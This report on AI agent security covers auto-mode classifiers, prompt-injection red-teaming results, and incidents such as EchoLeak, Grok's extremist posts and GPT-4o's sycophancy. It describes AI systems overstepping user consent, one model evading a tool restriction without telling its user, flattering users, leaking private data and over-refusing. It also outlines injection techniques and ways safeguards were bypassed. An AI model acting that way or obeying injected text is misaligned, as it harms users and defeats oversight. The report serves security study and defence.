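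The testers were not working on their own projects and may have assumed that no command could do real damage, so engineers might be more careful with their own systems. But a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

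### Automatic approval

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow an action. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the commands from the study. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the contents of web pages and files, which might contain an injection. A quick filter checks each action first, and a slower review checks any that the filter flags. Anthropic lists four possible causes of a dangerous action: an over-eager agent, an honest mistake, prompt injection, and a model pursuing a goal of its own. The classifier can block the action without determining its cause.

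In Anthropic's tests, an early version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real actions where an agent went further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorize an agent to overwrite the project's history.

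BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a harder test of 128 scenarios in which it was unclear what the user had authorized. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked. Some of the harm came from edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. This test and Anthropic's used different cases, so their rates are not comparable, but in both the classifier had difficulty judging how much the user had authorized.

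Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic commissioned an outside test in which no injection succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study. He also wants more independent evidence on injection. He doubts that any classifier could recognize the danger if a malicious software package came with instructions to run what looks like a routine setup command. Anthropic still recommends that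 people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Private data in permitted tool calls

An agent can also disclose private data while using the right tool for the right task. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models to prepare a product offer for an invented customer, whose profile listed age, gender, income bracket and occupation. An untrusted memo claimed that the offer had to include these details. The researchers used six levels of pressure in the memo and four levels of privacy policy. They ran each combination once on five model configurations, two from DeepSeek and three from Anthropic, for 120 sessions in all.

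The models put protected details into the tool call in 60 sessions, with an average of 3.25 of the four details in each of these calls. The disclosure rate ranged from 20.8% to 75.0% across models. Stronger privacy instructions reduced the overall rate from 66.7% to 26.7%. Under the strictest policy, the DeepSeek models disclosed no protected details, but the Claude models disclosed some in 8 of 18 sessions.

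These totals include 30 sessions without an explicit restriction. In the other 90, the models violated the stated policy 40 times (44.4%). The researchers ran only 24 sessions per model and recorded the tool calls without sending them anywhere. The results show that models will prepare such disclosures, but not how often real products leak data this way.

Ordinary permissions would not have prevented these disclosures, because the agent was allowed to read the profile and to use the tool. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions are authorized. Dong and colleagues propose software that checks the source, purpose and destination of each value before a tool call runs. CaMeL's labels could serve the same purpose, since they can record who may read each piece of data.

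The disclosures involve both prompt injection and over-compliance. An outsider wrote the memo, but used it only to claim that the agent's existing task required more information, not to divert the agent to a new task. The model supplied the information without checking the claim.

### Which measures address which cause

Measures that control how untrusted content affects an agent's actions work only against injection. CaMeL's planner could still misread its owner's request to clear out old newsletters, and the interpreter would then delete receipts too unless a policy prevented it.

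| Measure | Effect on prompt injection | Effect on over-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the planner from untrusted content | Prevents outsiders from adding actions | None |
| Accept content only from trusted senders | Reduces exposure to attacks | None |
| Train the model to refuse harmful requests and correct its user | Little, since most injected orders look harmless | Reduces it |
| State the limits of the task clearly | Leaves an attacker less room | Reduces overstepping |
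| Remove tools, or limit recipients and amounts | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Make actions reversible | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Check each action before it runs | Stops some attacks | Stops some overstepping |

Removing a tool is more reliable than telling an agent not to use it. In the experiment with paired emails, Llama could not have sent any of its unauthorized replies without a sending tool.

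Making actions reversible is useful when an agent needs a dangerous tool for its work. An assistant that moves deleted mail to a recoverable folder for 30 days can still tidy an inbox, and its owner can restore anything deleted by mistake. This does not help with disclosure, which can't be undone once the recipient has read the email. An operator might therefore let an assistant delete mail on its own but require approval before it writes to a new address. The owner would also get fewer approval requests and might read them more carefully.

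## Red-teaming competitions and developers' own tests

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo usually give every model the same stored attacks, but a real attacker who fails can revise the attack and try again. Red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses, imitates this more closely. Fixed tests tend to overstate security. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) for its adaptive attacks, which easily bypassed defences that had reported attack success rates of zero.

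Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a test in which the model operated a computer through its screen and used extended thinking, which means reasoning at length before acting. Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each scenario and never succeeded. Anthropic then obtained a stronger attacker from Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published three months later, reports that the new attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 78.6% of scenarios under the same conditions. Because the model was the same, the earlier zero had reflected the limits of the attacker.

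### The 2026 public competition

Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition with the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The researchers published the results in March 2026. The competition offered $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents built on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered coding, computer use and other tool use. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

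In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox, trying to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. If this works, the user misses the deadline and sees nothing wrong. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final reply gave no sign of it.

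Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates undercount harmful actions because of the second condition. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the other criteria in only about half of those cases. The rates also depend on how participants worked, since each draft they tried on a model counted as an attempt. A participant who first succeeded on the tenth draft had a success rate of 10%, despite having found a working attack.

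The results are less reassuring when measured by the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded. Excluding four scenarios from a preliminary round, participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

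More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attacks. The correlation between a model's attack success rate and its score on a test of difficult science questions was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than general ability.

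The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model only with attacks that beat weak models can therefore make it look safer than it is.

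Some attacks worked in many settings. One participant wrote 63 close variants of a template that presents the conversation as a simulation, and together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Of the 27 strategies the researchers identified, imitating the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. This fits Ye and colleagues' experiments on role confusion, although the next two strategies did almost as well, at 4.1% and 4.0%.

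Participants knew more than most real attackers. They could read the whole conversation up to the injection and knew which action they had to make the agent take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. However, a criminal group might invest far more than the participants did, and the competition did not test attacks that develop over several turns. Most of the models also ran with extended thinking off. The rerun attacks succeeded slightly less often against Kimi K2 with thinking on (30%) than with it off (35%).

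### How risk grows with repeated attempts

If each attempt has the same chance p of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark that can be compared with this formula. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The table compares these figures with two simple models of the risk.

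| Attempts | Reported | Same 4.7% chance in every scenario | No chance in 37% of scenarios, 7.5% chance in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The reported figures suggest that some scenarios were much more vulnerable than others. If all were equally vulnerable, at least one of a hundred attempts would almost always succeed. The figures fit much better if Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in about a third of the scenarios and was fairly easy to beat in the rest, although the real scenarios probably vary more gradually. A low average success rate can therefore hide tasks in which a persistent attacker will usually succeed, and an operator needs to know which tasks those are.

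Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 has one chart for indirect injection and another that adds direct injection and jailbreaks. The figures that The Decoder quotes, including the 63%, probably come from the second chart, so 63% is not the chance that a malicious web page eventually takes over an agent. Gray Swan and Anthropic later corrected grading errors in the benchmark. In Anthropic's updated results for indirect attacks alone, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 within a hundred attempts was 16.5%.

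Whether the rate per attempt or the rate per scenario matters more depends on the attacker. Someone determined to rob one company can keep sending its assistant new emails, so the chance of at least one success matters more. Someone who plants a text on a popular web page gets one attempt at each agent that reads it. If 100,000 agents read the page and 0.5% follow the planted instructions, the attack succeeds 500 times. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually can't practise on the system they are targeting and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is more reassuring in the first case than in the second, where the attacker can test the text in advance on a publicly available agent.

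### Results by type of task

Anthropic found that attacks on Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, succeeded much more often in some types of task than in others. In coding, Shade did not succeed in any scenario, even with 200 attempts at each. In computer use, with extended thinking and no safeguards, it succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%. In a separate browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.29% of attempts and 2.06% of scenarios.

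The gap between the first two results reflects the different difficulty of the tests as well as any difference between coding and computer use. The computer-use test used a stronger attacker that Gray Swan had developed against Claude, in simplified scenarios where the model always encountered the injection. VentureBeat nevertheless described the two results as the same attack moved from one environment to another.

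A later model can be less resistant than its predecessor. In computer use without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.46% of single attempts against Opus 4.7 and 7.14% against its successor, Opus 4.8. In coding, the rate rose from 2.34% to 7.03%. Anthropic considered Opus 4.8 a better compromise overall because it less often mistook harmless content for an injection and interrupted a legitimate task. Greater resistance to injection can therefore get in the way of legitimate work, much as over-refusal does, and a developer may deliberately accept less resistance to avoid this.

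Extended thinking also had no consistent effect. In coding, it lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% of attempts, but in the browser the rate rose from 17.8% to 31.5%.

Opus 5, released in July 2026, was much more resistant than Opus 4.8 in all these settings, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. With extended thinking and no safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.56% of coding attempts and 0.54% of computer-use attempts. With 200 attempts per scenario, they still succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 coding scenarios and one of 14 computer-use scenarios.

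The card also compares developers on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 indirect attacks across 28 scenarios. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
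| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards. It tested the others through their public services, which may have included such safeguards, so any effect of this difference would have favoured its competitors. Anthropic helped build the benchmark, but so did Gray Swan, other developers and two government institutes. The ranking also agrees with the public competition, where the model names were hidden and the Claude models were the most resistant.

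### Browser tests with and without safeguards

Anthropic's main safeguards against injection are probes of the model's activations. They check each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so a successful attack has to get past both.

Anthropic has changed its browser test several times. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded on two of the versions. The first has 389 scenarios, and the table shows results for models without extended thinking, with the probes and other protections of early 2026 as safeguards. The second has 129 harder scenarios, and the table shows results for models with extended thinking, with auto mode as the safeguard.

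| Test | Model | No safeguards | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 389 scenarios | Opus 4.5 | 5.06% | 0.40% |
| 389 scenarios | Opus 4.6 | 0.49% | 0.08% |
| 129 scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| 129 scenarios | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| 129 scenarios | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| 129 scenarios | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |

The first test was easier than the second, which is the only reason Opus 4.6 seems to have done better than Opus 5 without safeguards. In the second test, the safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. Without them, Mythos 5 was about 30 times as vulnerable as Sonnet 5, but no attack succeeded against either in auto mode. Anthropic had earlier reported a rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 with the safeguards in use at the model's launch.

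Safeguards helped less in computer use. For Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, they reduced the attack success rate from 7.14% to 5.11% of attempts, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from seven to eight out of 14. The extra scenario had one success in 200 attempts, so the rise was probably due to chance, but the safeguards did not measurably reduce the number of scenarios in which a persistent attacker could succeed.

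Safeguards also have to avoid blocking harmless content, because users may turn off one that keeps interrupting ordinary work. When Anthropic updated its safeguards for Opus 4.6, the new version let through 0.08% of attempted browser attacks, up from 0.03%, but raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real use.

### Malicious requests from users

Anthropic also tests whether its models refuse malicious requests from their own users, so prompt injection and over-compliance can be compared in the same model. In the coding test, Claude Code receives 61 malicious requests, such as help with malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as analysing the results of an authorized security test. It receives each request ten times. The computer-use test has 112 harmful tasks, including surveillance and the creation of abusive content. The table gives failure rates for prompt injection and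 over-compliance. The injection rates are for models with extended thinking.

| Failure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed an injection in the browser, no safeguards | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Obeyed an injection in coding, no safeguards | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| Did not refuse a malicious coding request | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| Did not refuse a malicious computer-use task | 18.3% | 6.3% |
| Did not complete a permitted coding request | 0.2% | 0.2% |

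In coding, Opus 5 obeyed injections less than a tenth as often as Opus 4.8 but was no better at refusing malicious users. This result supports treating prompt injection and over-compliance as separate problems, since a developer can greatly reduce one without changing the other. In computer use, Opus 5 improved on both. Anthropic says the gain in refusals came mainly from the model refusing more requests for information about private individuals and for fraudulent documents.

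The table does not show which cause is more common in practice. Skilled attackers wrote and refined the injections, whereas the malicious requests were fixed prompts. The refusal tests also left out safeguards that a product might add, and the model may have given only partial help with requests it did not refuse.

Changes in the test also affect the coding figures. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it reported that the model refused 95.08% of malicious coding requests and completed 92.12% of permitted ones. After updating the evaluation, it reported 89.42% and 99.82% for the same model. These shifts are larger than the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so only figures from the same version of the test are comparable.

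Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of malicious coding requests, more than Opus 5, but completed only 91.55% of the permitted ones. Anthropic acknowledged that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more often.

Added instructions can sometimes lead a model to refuse more malicious requests and also complete more permitted ones. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on an earlier set of requests, with and without an extended system prompt and a reminder to check whether each file was malicious. With these additions, refusals of malicious requests rose from 77.80% to 97.35%, and completion of permitted ones rose from 93.07% to 96.52%. Three other Claude models also improved on both measures. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mostly changed how readily a model refused. Anthropic's result may have been better because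 the reminder directed the model to specific evidence. Anthropic later removed the reminder because it no longer made a measurable difference.

In longer conversations testing child safety, Opus 4.8 often recognized a risk but then gave some help once the user offered an innocent explanation. In one, an adult asked about setting up private messaging with a minor, and the model warned against hiding it from the child's parents. The user then claimed to be the parent. The model accepted this, although it didn't fit the earlier messages, and explained how to change parental controls. Anthropic says the information was widely available and that Claude.ai's system prompt largely resolved such problems. The claim worked much like a forged approval in an email, except that it came from the user.

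Over-compliance also includes going too far for a user with a harmless goal. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. In one case, the model had instructions not to fetch web pages with command-line tools if its normal tools failed. It reasoned that the rule could not be meant to apply, fetched a page that way and did not tell the user. Anthropic says such actions were meant to complete the user's task, and this case involved no injected instruction.

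### Has Opus 5 solved browser injection?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases the claim in its title on Anthropic's result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios. It also reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The two statements are compatible because OpenAI was referring to the whole problem, while Anthropic's result concerns one product and one set of attacks. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) similarly considers prevention impossible in general but says developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

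The browser result is strong evidence of progress. Professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, the model always encountered them, and a program checked whether they had worked. None of the 1,290 attempts (ten in each of 129 scenarios) succeeded in auto mode, with or without extended thinking.

But the attackers did not adapt to Opus 5. When Anthropic introduced the 129 scenarios with Opus 4.8, it explained that the red-teamers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7 and warned that these attacks might miss weaknesses specific to other models. For Opus 5 in auto mode, the browser test was therefore closer to a fixed benchmark than to a test against an adaptive attacker. In the public competition, attacks that had beaten weaker models often failed against stronger ones, and Opus 4.5 lost its perfect result in computer use when Anthropic found a better attacker.

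The 129 scenarios are not a random sample of what browser agents encounter, and real attacks could be easier or harder to resist. Even if the sample were random, zero successes in 129 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

The claim also applies only to the browser. In a coding test that gave the attacker 200 attempts at each scenario, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 5 in four of 40 scenarios, even with probes enabled. That test did not include auto mode's classifier, which might have stopped some of the resulting actions.

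A better test would let skilled attackers work directly against Opus 5 in auto mode for several weeks, and would also measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes in that mode. Anthropic ran a one-week contest of this kind for Opus 4.8, but without the safeguards used in products. It was still setting up a similar contest for Opus 5 when it published the Opus 5 results.

Anthropic was more cautious about its earlier results. After improved safeguards reduced the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, the company called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and said that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

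### What developers publish

Most of these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Anthropic chooses the scenarios, the number of attempts and the safeguards, and benefits from good results. But it has published unflattering figures, including the rise in attack success from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

Other developers had published less than Anthropic by early 2026. VentureBeat compared the documents for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. Anthropic gave attack success rates for different types of task, for single and repeated attempts, and with and without safeguards. OpenAI gave benchmark scores but didn't break them down by type of task or number of attempts. Google described improvements over earlier models but didn't give absolute rates by type of task.

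This makes it easy to misjudge the developers. Gemini 3 has no figure comparable to the 78.6% rate for Opus 4.6, so buyers can't tell which model would do better on the same test, but they might assume that Gemini is safer because its figure is missing. Anthropic's own results are also hard to compare over time, because it dropped direct injection from its reports, retired the older Gray Swan benchmark once its models had nearly reached the maximum score, and replaced attackers that no longer succeeded. These changes keep the tests informative, but a lower rate in a new report does not necessarily mean that the model is safer.

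Independent tests can fill some of the gaps in developers' reports. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Promptfoo found a jailbreak success rate for GPT-5.2 of 4.3% in its baseline test and 78.5% in multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's report on the model had no equivalent figure.

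## Incidents and attacks in deployed products

Red-teamers attack agents in simulated software, so nobody loses money or files when an attack succeeds. Products in everyday use have also failed, and four cases from 2025 and early 2026 are well documented publicly. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. In June, security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a way to steal company data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software. In July, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler. Starting in December, Grok's image tools produced sexualized pictures of real people on request.

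As in the email assistant example, the table shows whose instruction the model followed in each case and whether that party was entitled to have it followed.

| Case | Whose instruction? | Entitled? | Design choice that enlarged the harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's extremist posts | xAI's, to match the tone of posts, and users', through leading questions | Yes as to tone and questions, no as to hate speech | System prompt lines that favoured engaging and offensive replies | Public posts, and xAI's own tests without figures |
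| GPT-4o's flattery | Users', often only implied | Yes as to support, no as to endorsing harmful plans | A training signal based on users' approval | A detailed account by OpenAI, without figures |
| EchoLeak | An outside sender's | No | Outside email and internal files in the same input | A working demonstration that led Microsoft to fix the product, no known victims |
| Grok's sexualized images | Users' | No, since the people pictured had not consented | Image editing open to everyone, with weak limits on sexual content | Public images, outside tests and an estimate of scale; courts have yet to test the claims about design |

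### Grok's extremist posts in July 2025

X users can ask Grok questions by tagging it in a post, and it replies publicly. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI changed Grok's published system prompt over the 4 July weekend. The new text told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic remarks. Some concerned an account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg repeatedly appeared in extreme left-wing activism. One user then asked which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. When another user asked why, Grok described rounding people up and sending them to camps, and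 called such measures effective. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

The question about a historical figure was a leading prompt that presupposed a problem somebody ought to deal with, but it did not ask for praise of Hitler, and Grok could have rejected the premise. Users also pointed out that Grok had identified the wrong person as Steinberg. CBS News reports that Grok admitted this several times but kept making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation.

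xAI explained itself late on 11 July in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to software that feeds the bot had added a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that xAI no longer intended to use. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

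To find out which instructions mattered, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove parts of a system and see what changes. It blamed three lines:

- Grok should speak bluntly, even if this offends people who care about political correctness.
- Grok should work out a post's tone, context and language and match them in its reply.
- Grok should reply as a human would, keep the exchange engaging and not repeat what the post already said.

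According to xAI, the instructions led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases to make a reply engaging. They also led it to reinforce leanings users had already shown, including hate speech in the same thread. xAI said the instruction about tone in particular made Grok prioritize consistency with earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

Grok reads earlier posts in the thread along with the latest question. If those posts are hateful, an instruction to reflect their tone in effect tells Grok to sound hateful. Its reply then becomes part of the thread, so the next question comes with more hateful text than the last. The rule against repeating a post may have made this worse, because matching a post's tone without restating its content requires adding something new.

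### Musk's explanation and xAI's

On 9 July, Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please and be manipulated. He was blaming both the users who provoked the bot and a weakness in the bot itself. In a statement two days later, xAI blamed instructions that its own software had supplied.

Musk's and xAI's explanations are compatible, since the instructions could have caused Grok's eagerness. But Musk's leaves out xAI's role in making Grok so compliant. It also doesn't explain the replies in which Grok, according to Engadget, praised Hitler or used Nazi references unprompted. xAI's explanation covers more of these replies. A hateful thread could trigger the instruction about tone even when the latest question was innocent, and the instruction about causing offence applied in every thread. Neither Musk nor xAI said how many of the replies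 were unprovoked, so it is unclear how much of the episode Musk's explanation accounts for.

Grok copied the tone of strangers' posts because xAI's own prompt included an instruction to match the tone of whatever it was answering, much as a user might tell an agent to do everything on a to-do list. xAI described the bot as "susceptible to existing X user posts". This resembles prompt injection, but the posts did not have to be disguised as instructions to change what Grok wrote. Grok would still have copied their tone if a perfect barrier between instructions and data had marked the posts as data.

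Over-compliance is therefore the better label, as long as it covers obeying operators too readily as well as users. An instruction to match the tone of a post is reasonable for jokes and football results, but a model should not apply it to calls for genocide. Some users may also have disguised what they wanted, in which case the replies they got would count as jailbreaks.

xAI's tests are the best causal evidence in any of the four cases, because its engineers changed the instructions and observed the effect. They are still weaker than the published experiments on system prompts. xAI gave no counts, and it had a reason to prefer a fault in old code to a fault in its model or in the prompt it had deliberately changed that weekend. The deprecated lines had presumably been in use at some earlier time. If Grok didn't praise Hitler then, something else must have contributed, such as a newer model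 or the new line about politically incorrect claims.

A different model might have resisted the same three lines. Researchers could check this by giving several models the lines and the original threads. The lines are probably not the only cause of Grok's weakness with such material, because xAI had already removed the lines when the ADL began the audit in August 2025 that ranked Grok last of six models.

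A system prompt had already caused trouble at xAI in May 2025, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. Czopek reports that xAI blamed an unauthorized modification of the prompt, promised to stop employees from changing it without review, and said it would publish its prompts. Someone without authority had written into the trusted instructions, which fits the wording of many definitions of prompt injection, but the model could not have detected this because the text arrived in the operator's own part of the input. The remedy is to control who can edit the prompt. Publishing the prompt would have helped little in July, since the deprecated lines came from other software and presumably did not appear in the published version.

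Grok 4, a newer model that xAI released on 9 July, sometimes gave its surname as "MechaHitler". According to xAI, as reported by The Decoder (2025), the model had no surname, searched the web for one and found a viral meme about the earlier posts. The model accepted what strangers had written about it, although nobody had planted an instruction in this case either. xAI responded by adding a line to the system prompt, which Willison (2025) reproduces, telling Grok not to trust outside sources on questions about its own identity.

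### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In Grok's case the operator's instructions encouraged the bad replies. OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage sycophancy, but the training for an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic anyway. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

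OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations and newer data. OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, such as an answer's correctness, its safety and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

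An invented example shows how each change can look harmless when the combination isn't. Suppose the total reward for an answer is:

reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user approval

Here w is the weight training gives to approval. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. Two changes each add 0.2 to w.

| Changes made | w | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
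|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Training favours the flattering answer over the candid one only with both changes in place, so a developer who tests them separately finds nothing wrong.

OpenAI tested the finished update before release. Its standard evaluations of behaviour, mathematics and coding generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy specifically. Its safety evaluations concentrated on a different kind of over-compliance, in which a model helps malicious users do direct harm. Refusal tests would also have missed the errors made by Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models.

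OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and preferences between answers, which a model could improve by flattering users. Approval of that kind was also part of what had made the model sycophantic.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the favourable figures and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

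The episode supports Sharma and colleagues' argument that training on what people prefer can reward agreement. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer, more cautious account, OpenAI described its view of the causes as an early assessment, said only that each change may have contributed, and gave no results from versions trained with one change left out. It also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, without evidence of a broad effect. It is much clearer that the update as a whole caused the problem than what role any one change played.

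The model encouraged users when it should have expressed concern or disagreed. Users were entitled to ask for encouragement, and most had no need to disguise their requests. No outsider had planted instructions either, which makes this the clearest example of over-compliance without malice on either side.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the clearest case of a product that could be made to follow an unauthorized instruction. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the email and files that the employee is allowed to open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could exploit this access by sending a single email.

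*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot that began with an email to an employee. The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something at work, it retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions, and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software contacted that address automatically, without a click, which delivered the details to the attacker.

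The sender had no account with the company and no right to direct its assistant, while the employee had asked a legitimate question. Copilot's willingness to help its user was not the problem, so training it to refuse more user requests would have been the wrong remedy.

Copilot could not send email on its own, and Microsoft had protected it with a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a limit on which sites the software could contact. The researchers got past all of these protections. The theft was possible because Copilot combined private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta. According to Windows Central, Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told reporters that Copilot's default settings had left most organizations exposed.

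TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft took nearly five months to repair the vulnerability. It had a fix ready by April but held it back when its engineers found further vulnerabilities in May. The company first tried to block the attack's routes through each affected program, which failed because the model behaved unpredictably and there were so many possible routes. We would expect this failure from David C's argument about confused deputies, because closing one route leaves the model just as likely to follow a stranger's text. The Aim researchers likewise told Fortune (2025) that the problem came from a fundamental flaw in how companies design such agents.

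*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the vulnerability 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Such scores describe what a flaw would allow an attacker to do, not how likely anyone is to try it or how many people it has harmed.

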